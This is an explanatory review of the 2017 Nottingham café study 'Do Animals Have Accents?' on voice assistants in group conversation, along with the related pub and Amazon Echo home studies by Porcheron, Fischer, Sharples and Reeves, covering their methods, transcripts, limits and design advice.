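# "Do Animals Have Accents?": the 2017 study of voice assistants in group conversation, and Stuart Reeves's work on the same question

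## What was studied, by whom, and how?

A voice assistant is software that people speak to and that answers by voice or on a screen. In the mid-2010s the familiar ones were Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, which came with a large share of phones and tablets. People press a button or say a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", then ask a question or give a command. Manufacturers promoted these assistants as "natural language" interfaces, suggesting that people could talk to them much as they talk to anyone else. Marketing for Amazon's Echo, a loudspeaker with a built-in assistant, also suggested that anyone in the household could just talk to it.

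Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen had already interviewed users and found a large gap between what people expected of assistants and what they got. Hannah Pelikan and Mathias Broth had studied how people adapt their speech when they talk one-to-one with a humanoid robot. In *Do Animals Have Accents?* (2017), Martin Porcheron, Joel Fischer and Sarah Sharples studied how people use an assistant during multi-party conversation, meaning talk among three or more people, any of whom may speak next. They chose a messier and more ordinary situation, in which friends are already talking when one of them turns to a phone and speaks to it.

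### The authors, and Stuart Reeves

All three authors were at the University of Nottingham. Porcheron and Fischer were in the computer science school's Mixed Reality Laboratory, and Sharples was in the Human Factors Research Group. They presented the paper at the 2017 conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW), which covers research on how groups use technology.

Stuart Reeves worked at the same laboratory but did not co-write the café study. A short blog post from the Mixed Reality Lab, *CSCW 2017 Paper and Workshop on 'talking with conversational agents'* (2017), mentions Reeves and Porcheron as members interested in analysing how people talk to such software. Porcheron and Fischer organised the workshop, held at the same conference, with five researchers from Stockholm, Edinburgh, IBM and Microsoft. Their proposal, *Talking with Conversational Agents in Collaborative Action*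 (2017), cites both the café study and the earlier pub study. *Some Conversational Challenges of Talking with Machines*, a position paper Reeves wrote for the workshop, is about the author's own difficulties with an Echo. A year later, Reeves joined the three café authors for a follow-up in people's homes, which Reeves and Porcheron (2018) described for a general audience in *Talking with Alexa*.

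### From the pub to the café

The café study is best read as a sequel to *Using Mobile Phones in Pub Talk*, which the same three authors had published a year earlier. That paper was about phone use in general and hardly concerned speech. Eleven people in three groups of friends went to a Nottingham pub with a researcher and two cameras, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. Porcheron and colleagues picked out 51 episodes of phone use from the recordings, and the conversation itself had prompted 47% of them. One group, for instance, could not agree on what a ballad was, and 27 seconds after the first attempt at a definition, a participant was getting her phone out of her bag and murmuring "to Google". When the reason lay outside the conversation, it was a notification about half the time.

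A touchscreen is silent and usually only one person can see it, so the others cannot easily tell whether somebody looking down at a phone is settling the group's argument or reading an email from work. The friends in the pub dealt with this by explaining what they were doing. One man sounded out the word "shorthand" as he typed it into his phone. At another point he interrupted a conversation about Christmas meals, apologised, and showed the table an email in tiny type, which explained why he had been holding the phone so close to his face. A woman who was looking up a breed of dog for a friend apologised for her slow connection and put the search off. Phone use still disrupted the conversation. People interrupted each other, missed gestures, and sometimes answered a friend's remark with only a "hm".

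Speech ought to remove much of this work. If a man asks his phone aloud what a ballad is, everyone in earshot knows what he is doing with it. Porcheron and colleagues went into the café expecting exactly this, namely that people who spoke to their devices would no longer need to explain what they were doing or hold up the screen for others to see. (They turned out to be largely wrong.)

The pub study supports that expectation less firmly than it may seem to, because Porcheron and colleagues excluded from their analysis episodes in which nobody explained the phone use or made it a topic of conversation. The study is therefore good evidence of how people explain their phone use to friends, but poor evidence of how often they do so.

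### The ideas behind the analysis

Both studies rely on ethnomethodology, which Ten Have (2005) describes as a kind of social inquiry into how members of a group create and maintain a sense of order and intelligibility in social life. At a bus stop, for example, nobody gives instructions, yet a newcomer can see at a glance where the queue ends. An ethnomethodologist wants to know what the people standing there are doing that makes this possible. Ethnomethodology, which Ten Have traces to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, is not a research method, despite its name.

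The central term is "accountable". Here, an action is accountable if others present can see it, understand it and ask about it. A guest who says "just checking the last bus" while unlocking a phone at dinner has made the phone use accountable. The term also keeps some of its ordinary suggestion of blame. Reeves and Porcheron point out that people usually speak to a household assistant in front of others, so someone who is rude to the machine may have to answer for it to the family.

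A closely related field, conversation analysis, studies recorded talk turn by turn, including pauses, overlaps and emphasis. A quick "fine!" and a flat "fine" after a second's silence are different answers to the same invitation, and a transcript that omits the silence loses the difference. Four concepts from conversation analysis matter for what follows.

Turn-taking is the way people settle who speaks next. The standard account comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, published in 1974. A speaker builds a turn out of units (a word, a phrase, a clause, a whole sentence) whose endings listeners can anticipate. At each possible ending a small set of rules applies, in order:

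1. If the speaker has selected someone, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the next possible ending.

"Bill, you want some?" calls on Bill to answer, while "anyone want some?" lets anyone answer. Listeners can tell when a speaker is about to finish, so most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap. The assistants in the café instead treated a pause as the sign that the user had finished.

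An adjacency pair is two linked turns in a conversation, where the first calls for the second. When one person says "hello", the other is expected to say "hello" back. When someone asks a question, everybody notices if no answer comes. Porcheron and colleagues describe the assistants of the time as mostly cycling through simple pairs like these.

Repair is how speakers fix a mishearing, a misunderstanding or a slip. In their 1977 paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks studied repair in a large body of taped conversations. For example, a student says "this year, I mean this quarter" and carries on, or a listener says "What?" and the speaker repeats the question. The person who caused the problem corrects it far more often than anyone else does, usually before the turn is over.

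The last of the four, recipient design, means shaping talk to suit the listener. A woman says "Mum" to her brother and "my mother" to a stranger. Sacks and colleagues apply the idea to the choice of words and topics and to how people begin and end a conversation.

All of these concepts come from the study of people talking to people. Reeves asked in the workshop paper whether they fit an exchange in which one side is software.

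### The café

Porcheron and colleagues held the new study in a café in a park pavilion, in a residential suburb close to schools and a university. They recruited three groups of four friends by email and social media and met them there on weekday afternoons over two months, while the café was open to the public. The seven men and five women were between 22 and 37 years old, with a mean age of just under 29. The researchers asked them beforehand whether they had ever used an assistant on a phone, but required no particular skill or habit. Each participant received a shopping voucher.

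Sessions lasted up to ninety minutes. The researchers recorded them with two wide-angle cameras on tripods and an audio recorder on the table. A researcher sat with the group and joined the conversation when it seemed relevant, a method called participant observation. Participants had no set tasks and did not have to use a device, but the researchers asked them to prefer the assistant to typing where they could. Afterwards, the researchers held an informal group interview to debrief participants, which did not shape the findings.

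The video recordings total 3.6 hours and contain 123 utterances to assistants, or requests, in 40 episodes. The authors watched the recordings repeatedly and picked out the stretches in which somebody used an assistant. They transcribed these, marking pauses in tenths of a second, overlapping speech in brackets and loud words in capitals, with a separate column for whatever the device said or displayed. They printed three of these stretches at length and organized the paper around them.

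### How much weight it can bear

The sample was very small, with twelve people in one café. The three printed transcripts cover only two of the three groups, because two come from the same session. The authors made the transcripts available, shortened in places for the paper, but readers have to trust their choice of what to show.

The request to use the assistant is a more serious matter, and it has caused some confusion. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis *Understanding conversation around technology use in casual-social settings*, which brings together the pub, café and home studies, Porcheron (2019) states that café participants were asked to prefer the assistant when they would normally type, and a little later that they "were not asked to use technology". The two statements are compatible if the request only concerned how participants used a phone they were going to pick up anyway.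 The café paper describes a slightly stronger request, closer to an invitation, in which the researchers asked the friends to socialise and to use an assistant when the opportunity arose.

Taking part in the study probably led the friends in the café to use the assistant more than usual. They had 40 episodes of use in 3.6 hours, or about 11 an hour. The friends in the pub had 51 episodes over three sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, or between 11 and 17 an hour, counting many kinds of phone use, including replies to notifications. So the friends in the café turned to an assistant nearly as often as the friends in the pub turned to their phones for anything. The comparison is rough, since the groups were different and the pub study left out some phone use, but it would be surprising if people talked to Siri that much on an afternoon without cameras.

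Porcheron and colleagues considered giving the groups tasks, but dropped the idea after a pilot study in which participants could do what they liked and were told to talk as they normally would. The pilot participants still chose to use assistants, which is a fair reason for not setting tasks. But the pilot only partly shows how much people would use an assistant if no researcher had shown an interest in whether they did, and Porcheron and colleagues report no figures from it.

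The researcher at the table also took part in the conversations. In the episode that gave the paper its title, the researcher took out a phone and asked it the same question. In another, the researcher advised a participant who was struggling with the wake phrase to press the button. In a third, one of the friends joked that the sun in their eyes was "all part of the study". The transcripts include the researcher's turns, marked with an R, so a reader can discount them but still can't tell how the conversation would have gone without the researcher there.

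The authors describe their findings as "entirely qualitative" and give counts only to describe the corpus. If a quarter of the requests recorded in the café had some feature, that doesn't mean a quarter of requests elsewhere would. The figures for failed requests need particular caution, because the authors picked a busy public room that they knew would be hard for speech recognition.

Within those limits, the design suits the question well. Researchers can learn from interviews that people find assistants annoying, but few people could report afterwards how long the table went quiet after a request, who leaned in to look at the screen, or what a friend said to cover for a device that had failed. Video records all of this. It also lets analysts check their interpretation of an unclear action against the next person's response, which shows how someone at the table understood it, and this check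 does not depend on sample size. A handful of well-recorded cases can show that a practice exists and how people carry it out. To learn how common the practice is, or whether it continues once the novelty has worn off and nobody has asked people to speak to their phones, researchers would need longer recordings of people using assistants for their own reasons.

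## What happened when someone at the table asked a voice assistant a question?

### Do animals have accents?

The friends in the first published transcript came from the UK, Romania and Austria, and they were comparing animal noises in different languages. Two conversations were going on at once. Antonius was recalling the Austrian versions, while Karl asked Lilly whether you could tell that a cat was French and then retold some scenes from a television show. Lilly picked up her phone and typed while he talked. When he finished, she pressed the assistant button, raised the phone to her mouth and asked whether animals have accents.

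After 2.1 seconds Gary looked over at her and said that they do, and that he thought he had read something about it. Lilly thought she had too. Gary explained that cows have different accents around the world, Karl heard "cars", and Gary and Lilly both said "cows". Lilly then asked her phone again, much louder. She waited 2.4 seconds, muttered "rubbish" and held the phone in front of Karl's face so that he could ask it. Karl asked just as loudly, but it didn't work for him either. The researcher had also taken out a phone, and asked it the same question. Lilly tried hers again at almost the same moment, and both phones returned search results. "It's working now!" she said, and she and the researcher began telling the others what the webpages said.

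Porcheron and colleagues write that Lilly succeeded on her fourth attempt, which is slightly confusing because Karl made the third. It was the fourth attempt on Lilly's phone, and the group asked five times in all, including the researcher's attempt.

All five requests used the same four words. Lilly's first was in an ordinary conversational tone, and only the volume and stress changed after that. The authors call this repetition, and they argue that people do it when they think the assistant has misheard a request or not heard it. In the café, 31 of the 123 requests (25%) repeated an earlier one word for word.

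That argument could be circular, since the main sign that Lilly thought the phone had misheard her is that she said the same thing louder. But the remark "it's working now" gives it some independent support. Lilly was treating the earlier failures as a fault in the phone, not in her wording.

People repeat themselves to each other for the same reason, as Gary and Lilly did with "cows". They knew which word to repeat because Karl had said "cars?", so they could tell what he had heard. Lilly's phone made no sound, and the transcript records nothing on its screen that would have helped anyone at the table work out what had gone wrong.

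### Why Gary answered

Lilly had asked a phone a question, and a friend answered it. To explain this, Porcheron and colleagues draw on research about questions in groups. In *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, Stivers and Robinson (2006) examined about 260 questions from video recordings of American families, friends and medical appointments. The person the speaker had selected answered roughly 85% of them. When that person hesitated or could not answer, someone else might answer instead, and the others did not treat this as breaking the rules. In one recording, a mother asks the father, who is on the phone, what he is doing. He says nothing for 0.7 seconds, and their son answers for him. Stivers and Robinson conclude that getting an answer matters more to people than who gives it.

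Gary's reply fits this well, because it came after a silence three times as long as the father's. But he may have thought Lilly was asking the table, since he looked at her only after she had finished, and she had spoken in the tone she would have used with a friend. The transcript doesn't show which reading is right. Either way, everyone nearby hears a spoken request as a question and any of them may answer it, whereas a typed search would have given Gary nothing to answer.

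His answer did not stop her from asking the phone again, even though she had just agreed with him.

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analyses a very similar exchange in a more recent recording of a card game in Brittany, where a beginner, Cédric, was learning the rules from ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone. He asked it how many cards each player should get, but it carried on with another part of the rules. Guillaume, who knew the game, held up three fingers and mouthed the number. Cédric asked the phone again anyway, and it said ten. Guillaume shook his head and held up three fingers again, and another player whispered a doubtful "ten cards?". Cédric then told the phone that they preferred three, and it replied that three was perfect.

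Gary could answer aloud because Lilly's phone picked up speech only briefly after she pressed the button. The voice mode in the card game processed any speech it detected as input, so a spoken answer from Guillaume would probably have triggered another reply. Rudaz and colleagues point out that a few excerpts are a weak basis for generalising. Still, this one suggests that friends keep answering each other's requests when the software improves, and that software that picks up more speech can lead them to answer more quietly.

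### The silence after a request

In the café transcripts, a silence far longer than the usual gap between speakers often followed a request to the voice assistant. The silence lasted more than two seconds after each of Lilly's first two requests, nearly six seconds after one of Gary's in the second transcript, and more than four seconds after Julia's in the third.

Porcheron and colleagues describe this silence as something the group produces together. The person asking has to stop talking, because the assistant treats a pause as the end of the request. The others could speak but don't, because they are waiting for the result. They look at the phone or at the person holding it, and some lean in, so each can see that the others are waiting too. The researchers compare the silence to the way people at a dinner party might wait after somebody has asked a question.

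"Do Animals Have Accents?" calls the silence a "lapse", a term from Elliott Hoey's *Lapses* (2015) for a silence in which everyone present passes up the chance to speak. Hoey found that people may treat such a silence as a fitting end to the talk, as something they can simply allow to develop, or as a noticeable absence of talk. The café silences look most like the second kind. The term fits a little awkwardly here, because if Lilly has selected the phone to speak next, the silence belongs to the phone by the usual turn-taking rules, and her friends have no turn to pass up.

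It is also unclear how often a request silenced the table. Porcheron and colleagues call the silence routine, but they give no count, and they note that people sometimes carried on talking. Gary broke the first silence in the first transcript. The video is still good evidence that a request can silence a whole table.

### Calling "mama"

The second transcript comes from the same session. Gary had saved his mother in his phone's address book as "mama", the Romanian spelling, and he wondered whether Siri would find her if he asked it to call his mother. He discussed this with the researcher sitting next to him while the others talked among themselves.

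Gary said "hey Siri", but the screen stayed dark. He said it again, and the researcher remarked that pressing the button would be easier. The third "hey Siri" worked, and Gary told the phone to call his mother. He held it between them, and they both watched the screen for 5.9 seconds before a question about his mother's name appeared. Gary answered "my mother is mama", and the screen showed that Siri could not find anyone called "mamma", with an extra m. He gave up soon afterwards.

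Siri's question about the name was one of the more conversational things an assistant did in the café. People often answer a question with another that they need to settle first, as when a customer asks for a coffee and the barista asks what size. Porcheron and colleagues see Siri's question as this kind of insertion, and as a simple form of repair. The repair failed because of the spelling. The software seems to have recognized the sound of "mama" correctly and then searched for the wrong string of letters, so Gary's problem doesn't fit neatly under either mishearing or misunderstanding. Saying the word louder would hardly have helped, and a different word would not have matched the address book.

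The episode also shows how much people relied on looking at the phone when they talked to it. They used a wake phrase in only 12 of the 40 episodes (30%) and otherwise pressed a button. After the wake phrase, they nearly always paused until the screen showed that the phone was listening. Somebody went straight on to the request only once in all the recordings.

The authors had expected that with speech, people would not have to explain and share screens as they had in the pub. This was true of the request, which everybody in earshot could hear. But the response often appeared silently on a screen one person was holding, so the others still needed some way to find out what it was.

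Gary held his phone where the researcher could read it, and Lilly said "rubbish". She wasn't obviously talking to anyone, but the others could tell from her remark that the phone had failed. They could tell even when someone just asked the question again. In the pub, the friends had mostly explained what they were doing, while in the café much of the explaining was about what the phone had or hadn't done.

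Porcheron and colleagues attributed the screen-sharing partly to the phones' continued reliance on touch. Spoken answers did not remove the need for a screen. The researcher's phone, for example, said aloud that it had found something on the web, but the researcher had to tap the top result to learn what it was.

### What time is sunset?

In the third transcript, from another group, the late-afternoon winter sun was shining into Harry's eyes. He refused to move, saying he would be fine in about three minutes. Julia opened the cover of her iPad, waited for the laughter to die down, pressed the button and asked what time the sun would set. Everybody looked at the iPad, which after about four seconds showed a clock with the current time.

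The group took a moment to see what was wrong. Sally swore at the clock for being analogue, and Harry asked whether the answer was for today. Then Julia realised that the iPad had "misunderstood". She began to explain how it had interpreted her question, and Harry finished her sentence with "time now". When she wondered what to ask instead, Harry suggested "what time will the sun set?", but she was already holding down the button. After another four seconds and a prompt on the screen, she asked "when does the sun go down?" and got an answer the group accepted.

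This is refinement, in which someone puts a failed request into new words but wants the same thing. There were 22 refinements among the 123 requests (18%). Porcheron and colleagues argue that people refine when they think the assistant has heard the words and misunderstood them, and here the evidence is better than it is for repetition, because Julia gave her diagnosis aloud before she changed the wording. Her new question fits the diagnosis as well. Harry's version still contained the word "time", which had presumably produced the clock, and hers did not. (She may simply have been thinking of her own wording while he spoke.)

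A wrong answer is more useful here than no answer. The clock gave Julia and Harry something to reason from, but Lilly had little information and could only try again. So whether people repeat a question or refine it depends a good deal on what the device shows them about its mistake.

Users of some commercial assistants still have to find the right words. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month case study of one adult with Down syndrome, found that the assistant depended on particular wordings and could not keep track of the conversation over several turns. One user's difficulties cannot show how common the problem is.

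Julia's friend Harry helped to work out what had gone wrong and then suggested a better question. He needed no explanation, since he had heard the request and could see the clock. Porcheron and colleagues say that speech has a "democratising" effect on device use, meaning that anyone present can join in uninvited, and that a device built for one person becomes something a group can use together.

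Friends in the pub had also worked together over a touchscreen. When Dayna could not spell "schnauzer" during the dog-breed search that Porcheron and colleagues recorded there, her friend Cally leaned over the phone and spelled it out. Cally had asked for the search and knew what it was for, but somebody across the table would have had to ask. In the café, anyone who heard Julia's question already knew what she was trying to find out.

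That difference is real, but "democratising" is too strong a word for it. Harry had to see the screen as well as hear the request to be able to help, and a group could see Julia's iPad more easily than a phone. People also didn't always join in when they could. Antonius has no lines in the printed part of the conversation about accents, and the rest of the table left the call to Gary and the researcher.

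Engineers have since had to decide what an assistant should do when a bystander helps with a request. *Still Between Us?* (2026) sorts such interruptions into types. One is supplying a word the speaker is struggling to remember, such as a restaurant's name, and another is adding a detail, such as extra cheese on a pizza order. Harry's suggestion is close to the first type, but Julia was looking for words the software would understand, and he had first helped her see why the earlier ones had failed.

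### Many failures, few defeats

Repetitions and refinements made up 53 of the 123 requests, or about 43%. Porcheron and colleagues still report that each episode was typically successful in the end, and that people very rarely abandoned a request. Both can be true because the 43% is a share of individual requests, while success is measured over whole episodes, of which there were 40, with about three requests in each. Lilly got her search results even though her phone failed three times out of four, and Julia's group learned when the sun would set after her iPad failed once in two attempts.

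The 43% counts second and later attempts, so it isn't quite a failure rate either, because it leaves out failures after which somebody gives up, such as Gary's "mamma". It is unclear whether his repeated "hey Siri" counts as a repetition. The authors don't say how many episodes succeeded, and one of the three they chose to print did not. Their "typically" is probably right, given how closely they watched the recordings, but readers can't check it.

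The friends in the café may also have kept trying partly because people with time to spare can enjoy watching a phone fail to understand a simple question. Someone alone and in a hurry might have started typing after the first "rubbish".

Porcheron and colleagues also counted the requests by form. They found 42 questions (34%), like Lilly's and Julia's, and 26 commands (21%), like Gary's. They don't break down the remaining 55, though they mention strings of keywords as another common form. Luger and Sellen's interviews had suggested that people preferred keywords in public and kept full questions and commands for when they were alone. But more than half of the requests in a busy café were questions or commands, which suggests that being among friends may matter more than being in public.

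### The general sequence

From all this, Porcheron and colleagues derive a general account of how a request works in a group. They call it the "machinery" of the interaction, a term from Harvey Sacks, one of the founders of conversation analysis, for the methods that people use again and again whoever they happen to be. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone becomes the person who will ask. Usually people select themselves, as Julia did, but one person can also select another, as Lilly did when she held her phone out to Karl.
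2. That person picks up the device, starts the assistant with a button or a wake phrase, and makes the request. The wording may be their own or something the group has worked out together.
3. The others respond. They may fall silent and watch the device or the person using it, or they may go on talking, and one of them may answer the question.
4. The person who asked lets the others know what the assistant has done, by showing them the screen or by commenting on the result.
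5. If the request has failed, someone repeats it after an apparent mishearing or refines it after an apparent misunderstanding, and much of the sequence starts again.

The account describes a group attending to the device, except in the third step, where people may talk instead of waiting. It fits Julia's table almost perfectly but Lilly's less well, where Gary answered, Karl misheard him and the researcher asked a second phone while the first was still in use. Gary also gave up, and the sequence has no step for that.

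## What did recordings from homes add, and what design advice followed?

In the café study, a researcher sat with the friends and had asked them to use an assistant when they could. Reeves joined Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues for the next study, *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018). They gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month and let them use it as they liked, with no researcher present. Three were couples and two were families with two children. Four households put the Echo in a kitchen or dining area, and one put it in the living room.

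### Recording without a researcher

Porcheron built a recorder out of a conference microphone and a credit-card-sized computer. *Talking with Alexa at home* (Porcheron and Reeves, 2018) explains that it listened all the time but kept only the latest minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded one more, or longer if somebody used the Echo again, so the researchers could hear what led up to a request and what followed. Lights showed when the device was recording, and people could turn it off with a button.

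The recordings came to just over six hours, with some 883 requests in 185 sequences. That is nearly five requests per sequence, compared with three per episode in the café, though the researchers may not have drawn the boundaries in the same way. (The "hundreds of hours" of audio that Reeves and Porcheron mention in their magazine article is hard to square with a recorder that saved a couple of minutes around each use.)

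The recorder had no camera, so the recordings don't show who looked at the Echo or pulled a face. Barthel, Helmer and Reineke (2023), in *First users' interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, describe a later study of six German households that used a copy of the recorder. In the one household whose recordings they had checked completely, the recorder had missed 86 of 468 commands, probably because it had not detected the wake word. The Nottingham recordings probably have similar gaps, since the original recorder struggled with some accents and the researchers had to adjust its sensitivity remotely.

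Every excerpt in the 2018 paper comes from a single family, the Kents (not their real name), who had owned their Echo for about a week. Porcheron and colleagues say they found the same practices in the other households, and later articles print a few excerpts from those. The early date of the recordings is harder to discount, because the Kents were still playing with a new device. In the German homes, use fell steadily over seven to ten weeks. Barthel and colleagues' statistical model starts at 31 commands a day and drops by about 4% with each day of use, which would leave around ten a day after thirty days.

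### Dinner with the Kents

Susan and Carl Kent were having dinner with their children, Emma and Liam, on Mother's Day. Susan said that "in a minute" she would like to play Beat the Intro, an Echo game in which players identify a song from its first few seconds. Liam said "oh no". Susan asked for the game anyway, but it didn't start. Before trying again, she told Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff", and Carl added the green stuff and then the brown stuff to the list.

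Much of what followed resembled what had happened in the café. Carl took over and asked for "beat the intro", Emma put "play" in front of it, and Susan later put "skills", Amazon's name for add-on programs, in front. They also varied how they pronounced "Alexa". *User practices in dealing with trouble in interactions with virtual assistants*, a study of German speakers, describes people doing much the same when requests failed. They repeated the requests, altered them, or made related new ones.

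The silence seen in the café video also occurred at home. The laughter in the room died down as Susan said "Alexa", and nobody spoke for 4.5 seconds after her request. Porcheron and colleagues suggest that keeping quiet helps the device pick out the request and lets everyone hear the reply. This evidence is weaker than the café video because people at dinner are sometimes quiet because they are eating, but eating doesn't easily explain why the laughter subsided just when she said the wake word.

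The family also had to work out when a silence meant that a request had failed. The Echo normally took at least a second to respond, so a pause that would be awkward between people didn't at first signal a problem. After about five seconds with no reply to Carl, Emma remarked that "she" didn't like that, and Emma repeated this after Susan's attempt.

Trouble was common in the other homes as well. In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design*, Fischer, Reeves and colleagues (2019) went back to the same recordings and found that only a minority of sequences were straightforward, as when a man called Rob asked for a radio station and got it. They give no figure. In the German homes, the Echo's own transcripts were wrong for only 8% of the commands it logged. Both findings can be right, because the logs leave out some commands that got no response, and software can transcribe a request perfectly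 and still fail to carry it out.

### Whose turn is it with Alexa?

In the home recordings, people competed to use the device, which had not happened in the café. There, Karl spoke to Lilly's phone only because she held it out to him. The Kents' Echo stood on a bookcase and would respond to anyone.

After a round of Beat the Intro, Susan was looking up the name of another quiz on her phone. Her daughter Emma took the opportunity to say "Alexa". Susan said "No, hold on a minute", but Emma went on with "resume music" and raised her voice when Susan tried to talk over her. The music started and Emma laughed. The children had a running joke of asking for music their parents didn't want to hear.

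A few minutes earlier, the dispute had been about who had the right to choose the game. When Liam objected to Beat the Intro, Carl said "it's Mother's Day?", which Porcheron and colleagues take as a reminder that the choice was Susan's. Their reading is persuasive because Carl said this right after Liam's protests and didn't need to explain it. Susan's own announcement, "I'd like to play", also prepared the others for a game involving all of them. Such announcements were rare in the recordings. Unlike picking up a phone in the pub, saying "Alexa" already told everyone what was going on.

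People could also object to how somebody spoke to the device. *This Is Not What We Wanted* (Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer, 2019) describes a New Year's party in another household, where a guest called Isabel asked for "some New Year's music" and got instrumental jazz. The host, Nikos, told Alexa to shut up. Isabel, laughing, then told Alexa that Nikos apologised for being so rude. She was using the Echo to tease Nikos in front of the other guests.

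Nikos and Isabel had made that request together. Nikos said "Alexa", and 2.6 seconds later Isabel said the rest. Other people in the room also made use of the pause after the wake word, which is probably the most original observation in the home study. The Kents treated "Alexa" as a complete unit, after which someone else could speak. Carl said a quiet "yeah" in the 1.1 seconds between Susan's "Alexa" and her request for the game. When Emma tried, he used the pause to ask whether the game was really called Beat the Intro, and she continued her request as if he hadn't spoken.

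People in the café had also paused after the wake phrase, but at home, after only a week, the pause had become regular enough for others to anticipate and use. It is less certain that Carl's question fitted entirely within the pause. The 2018 transcript places it wholly inside a 1.3-second gap, but the 2019 transcript of the same moment gives the gap as about a second and doesn't mark where the question ended. If Carl was still talking when Emma said "play beat the intro", his voice may have contributed to the Echo offering her a radio station for "b b intro".

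### One person and an Echo

Some of the Kents' problems came from having four people around one device, but many also arise when someone uses an Echo alone. Reeves had shown this in his 2017 workshop paper, with three short transcripts of his own use. He presented them as preliminary observations and described four kinds of trouble.

He immediately had trouble with wording. A new user has to guess what an Echo can respond to and how to phrase it, and the device's behaviour offers little guidance. It was also awkward to choose whom to address. At a busy table, a speaker can direct a question to one person by putting a name at the end, as in "what's the time, Bill?" The Echo needed its name at the beginning, so people had to decide that they were talking to it before they said anything else. This also produced the gap that Carl found so useful.

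The third trouble Reeves describes is with taking turns and correcting oneself. He asked for the best way to get to Heathrow airport, and after 1.9 seconds without a reply he added "from Nottingham". A human listener would have taken this into account. But the Echo began to apologise for not knowing the answer just as he spoke, and the extra words did not change its reply. The delay before each reply encouraged such additions, but by then the device had stopped taking them in.

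The fourth is linking one request to the one before it. While testing the Echo, Reeves and a companion asked about the weather in Denver, and it forecast snow. When the companion asked "what about next week", the Echo began a seven-day forecast for Nottingham. Anyone following the conversation would have known the question was still about Denver.

The Echo could keep track of a topic for longer when it asked the questions. When Reeves tried to add the workshop he was writing for to his calendar, the Echo asked for the date and then the name of the event. It proposed five in the afternoon. He corrected this to "nine to five p.m.", and it then proposed 4:51, apparently because the software had interpreted his words as nine minutes to five. He said "no, nine a.m.", but the Echo cancelled the event before he could give the finishing time.

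A researcher trying out a device will test it harder than most people do, and three transcripts can't show how often these difficulties occur. The home recordings make up for some of that, at least for wording and turn-taking, because the Kents had similar difficulties when they only wanted a quiz.

### What should designers do about it?

In the café paper, Porcheron and colleagues mostly proposed that assistants should do more to repair misunderstandings. An assistant could explain why a request had failed or suggest how to reword it, perhaps as search engines complete a half-typed query. It could ask for different words or for a spelling, which would have helped with Gary's "mama". It could also listen for phrases such as "oh no, I meant", so that people could correct a request without starting again. And it could use failed requests to interpret the next one, though they concede that this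 might mean some loss of privacy.

These ideas are sensible, but listening for "I meant" would help in fewer cases than it seems, because people often correct themselves without any such phrase. Reeves just said "from Nottingham", and an assistant that relied on particular words would have missed the correction. Using earlier failures looks more promising for a family like the Kents, who made several nearly identical requests in a row.

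By the time of the home study, Porcheron and colleagues had rejected the term "conversational interface", and they advised designers to focus on requests and responses. They suggested asking whether people would find a request awkward to say in front of others or would have to explain themselves, and what someone could do after hearing a response.

The Kents' attempt to start a quiz shows why the second question matters. Susan said "set us a family quiz", and the Echo replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard, although she hadn't asked one. The software probably didn't recognise "set" as a command, but the reply didn't identify that word as the problem. Emma left out "us" and got much the same reply. Liam added "please", which made the others laugh, and the Echo said it was "not able to understand" that question either. Carl cut the request down to "family quiz".

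Reeves and colleagues contrast this with the reply to Emma's earlier request for Beat the Intro, when the Echo asked whether she wanted to hear a station for "b b intro". That reply was also wrong, but Emma could tell from it what the device had picked up and what it was going to do, and she had a chance to refuse. She refused more than once, and the Echo didn't play the station. Julia's group had the same advantage in the café when the iPad showed them a clock.

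The contrast is a little too neat, though, because the better reply helped the family out of a misunderstanding but brought them no closer to playing Beat the Intro. Emma's "no" ended the exchange, Carl protested that they had played the game the other night, and Susan's next attempt met with silence.

The quiz supports the advice more strongly than the 2019 article shows, because the article's transcript stops at Carl's "family quiz". In the longer version from 2018, he then tried "enable family quiz", and the Echo asked whether he wanted to enable something called Neil Family Quiz. Susan answered, "YES!" It may not have been the quiz they had in mind, but after a string of apologies from the Echo, the family had a question that one of them could answer. However, Carl had to find the word "enable" without any help from the Echo's replies.

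A reply of this kind might have helped at the New Year's party. The Echo's logs show that it had mistranscribed Isabel's request, but it announced a jazz station with no sign of doubt. Reeves and Porcheron suggest that it could have asked whether she wanted jazz. They and Fischer also point out that "New Year's music" is generally hard to search for, since it is neither a genre nor an artist. But because of the transcription error, this recording can't show whether the Echo would have handled that kind of search.

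Fischer and colleagues developed their advice around "progressivity", the concern with keeping an interaction moving, which Stivers and Robinson had studied in people's answers to questions. They give designers five questions to ask about a response: could it be shorter, does it let people judge what the device has understood, does it give them information they can use when a request fails, can they supply more information than the device asked for, and how easily can they correct or stop the exchange?

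The authors acknowledge that if an assistant checks every request before acting, people have to sit through a lot of checking. When Rob asked for his radio station, the assistant avoided this problem by naming the station as it started to play it. A mistake would have been obvious, and he would have lost only a few seconds.

Fischer and colleagues make a weaker case for giving reasons. When Rob asked for white noise, drawing out the word "start", the Echo said it was having trouble understanding. He repeated the request with a shorter "start", and it worked. Fischer and colleagues think the reply may have helped him see his pronunciation as the problem. Perhaps it did, but people in the café also repeated themselves when their phones gave no explanation. The Kents got a message about "understanding" too, and Carl responded by changing the words. A vague reason seems to leave people guessing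 about as much as no reason would, whereas Emma could tell from "b b intro" exactly what had gone wrong.

Some of this advice was not new. Fischer and colleagues note that Google had recommended in its guidelines that designers confirm what a user had said in certain cases, and that IBM had advised them to show what the system had understood. The Nottingham researchers added recordings in which designers could hear what happens in a family when a device does neither. They did not build an assistant that followed their proposals and try it in the Kents' home, so how much time it would have saved at dinner is unknown.

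## Is a voice assistant a participant in the conversation?

"Do Animals Have Accents?" answers both yes and no. Much of the talk with assistants resembled ordinary conversation, with questions, instructions and some simple repair. People also reworded failed requests to suit the software, much as speakers choose their words to suit a listener.

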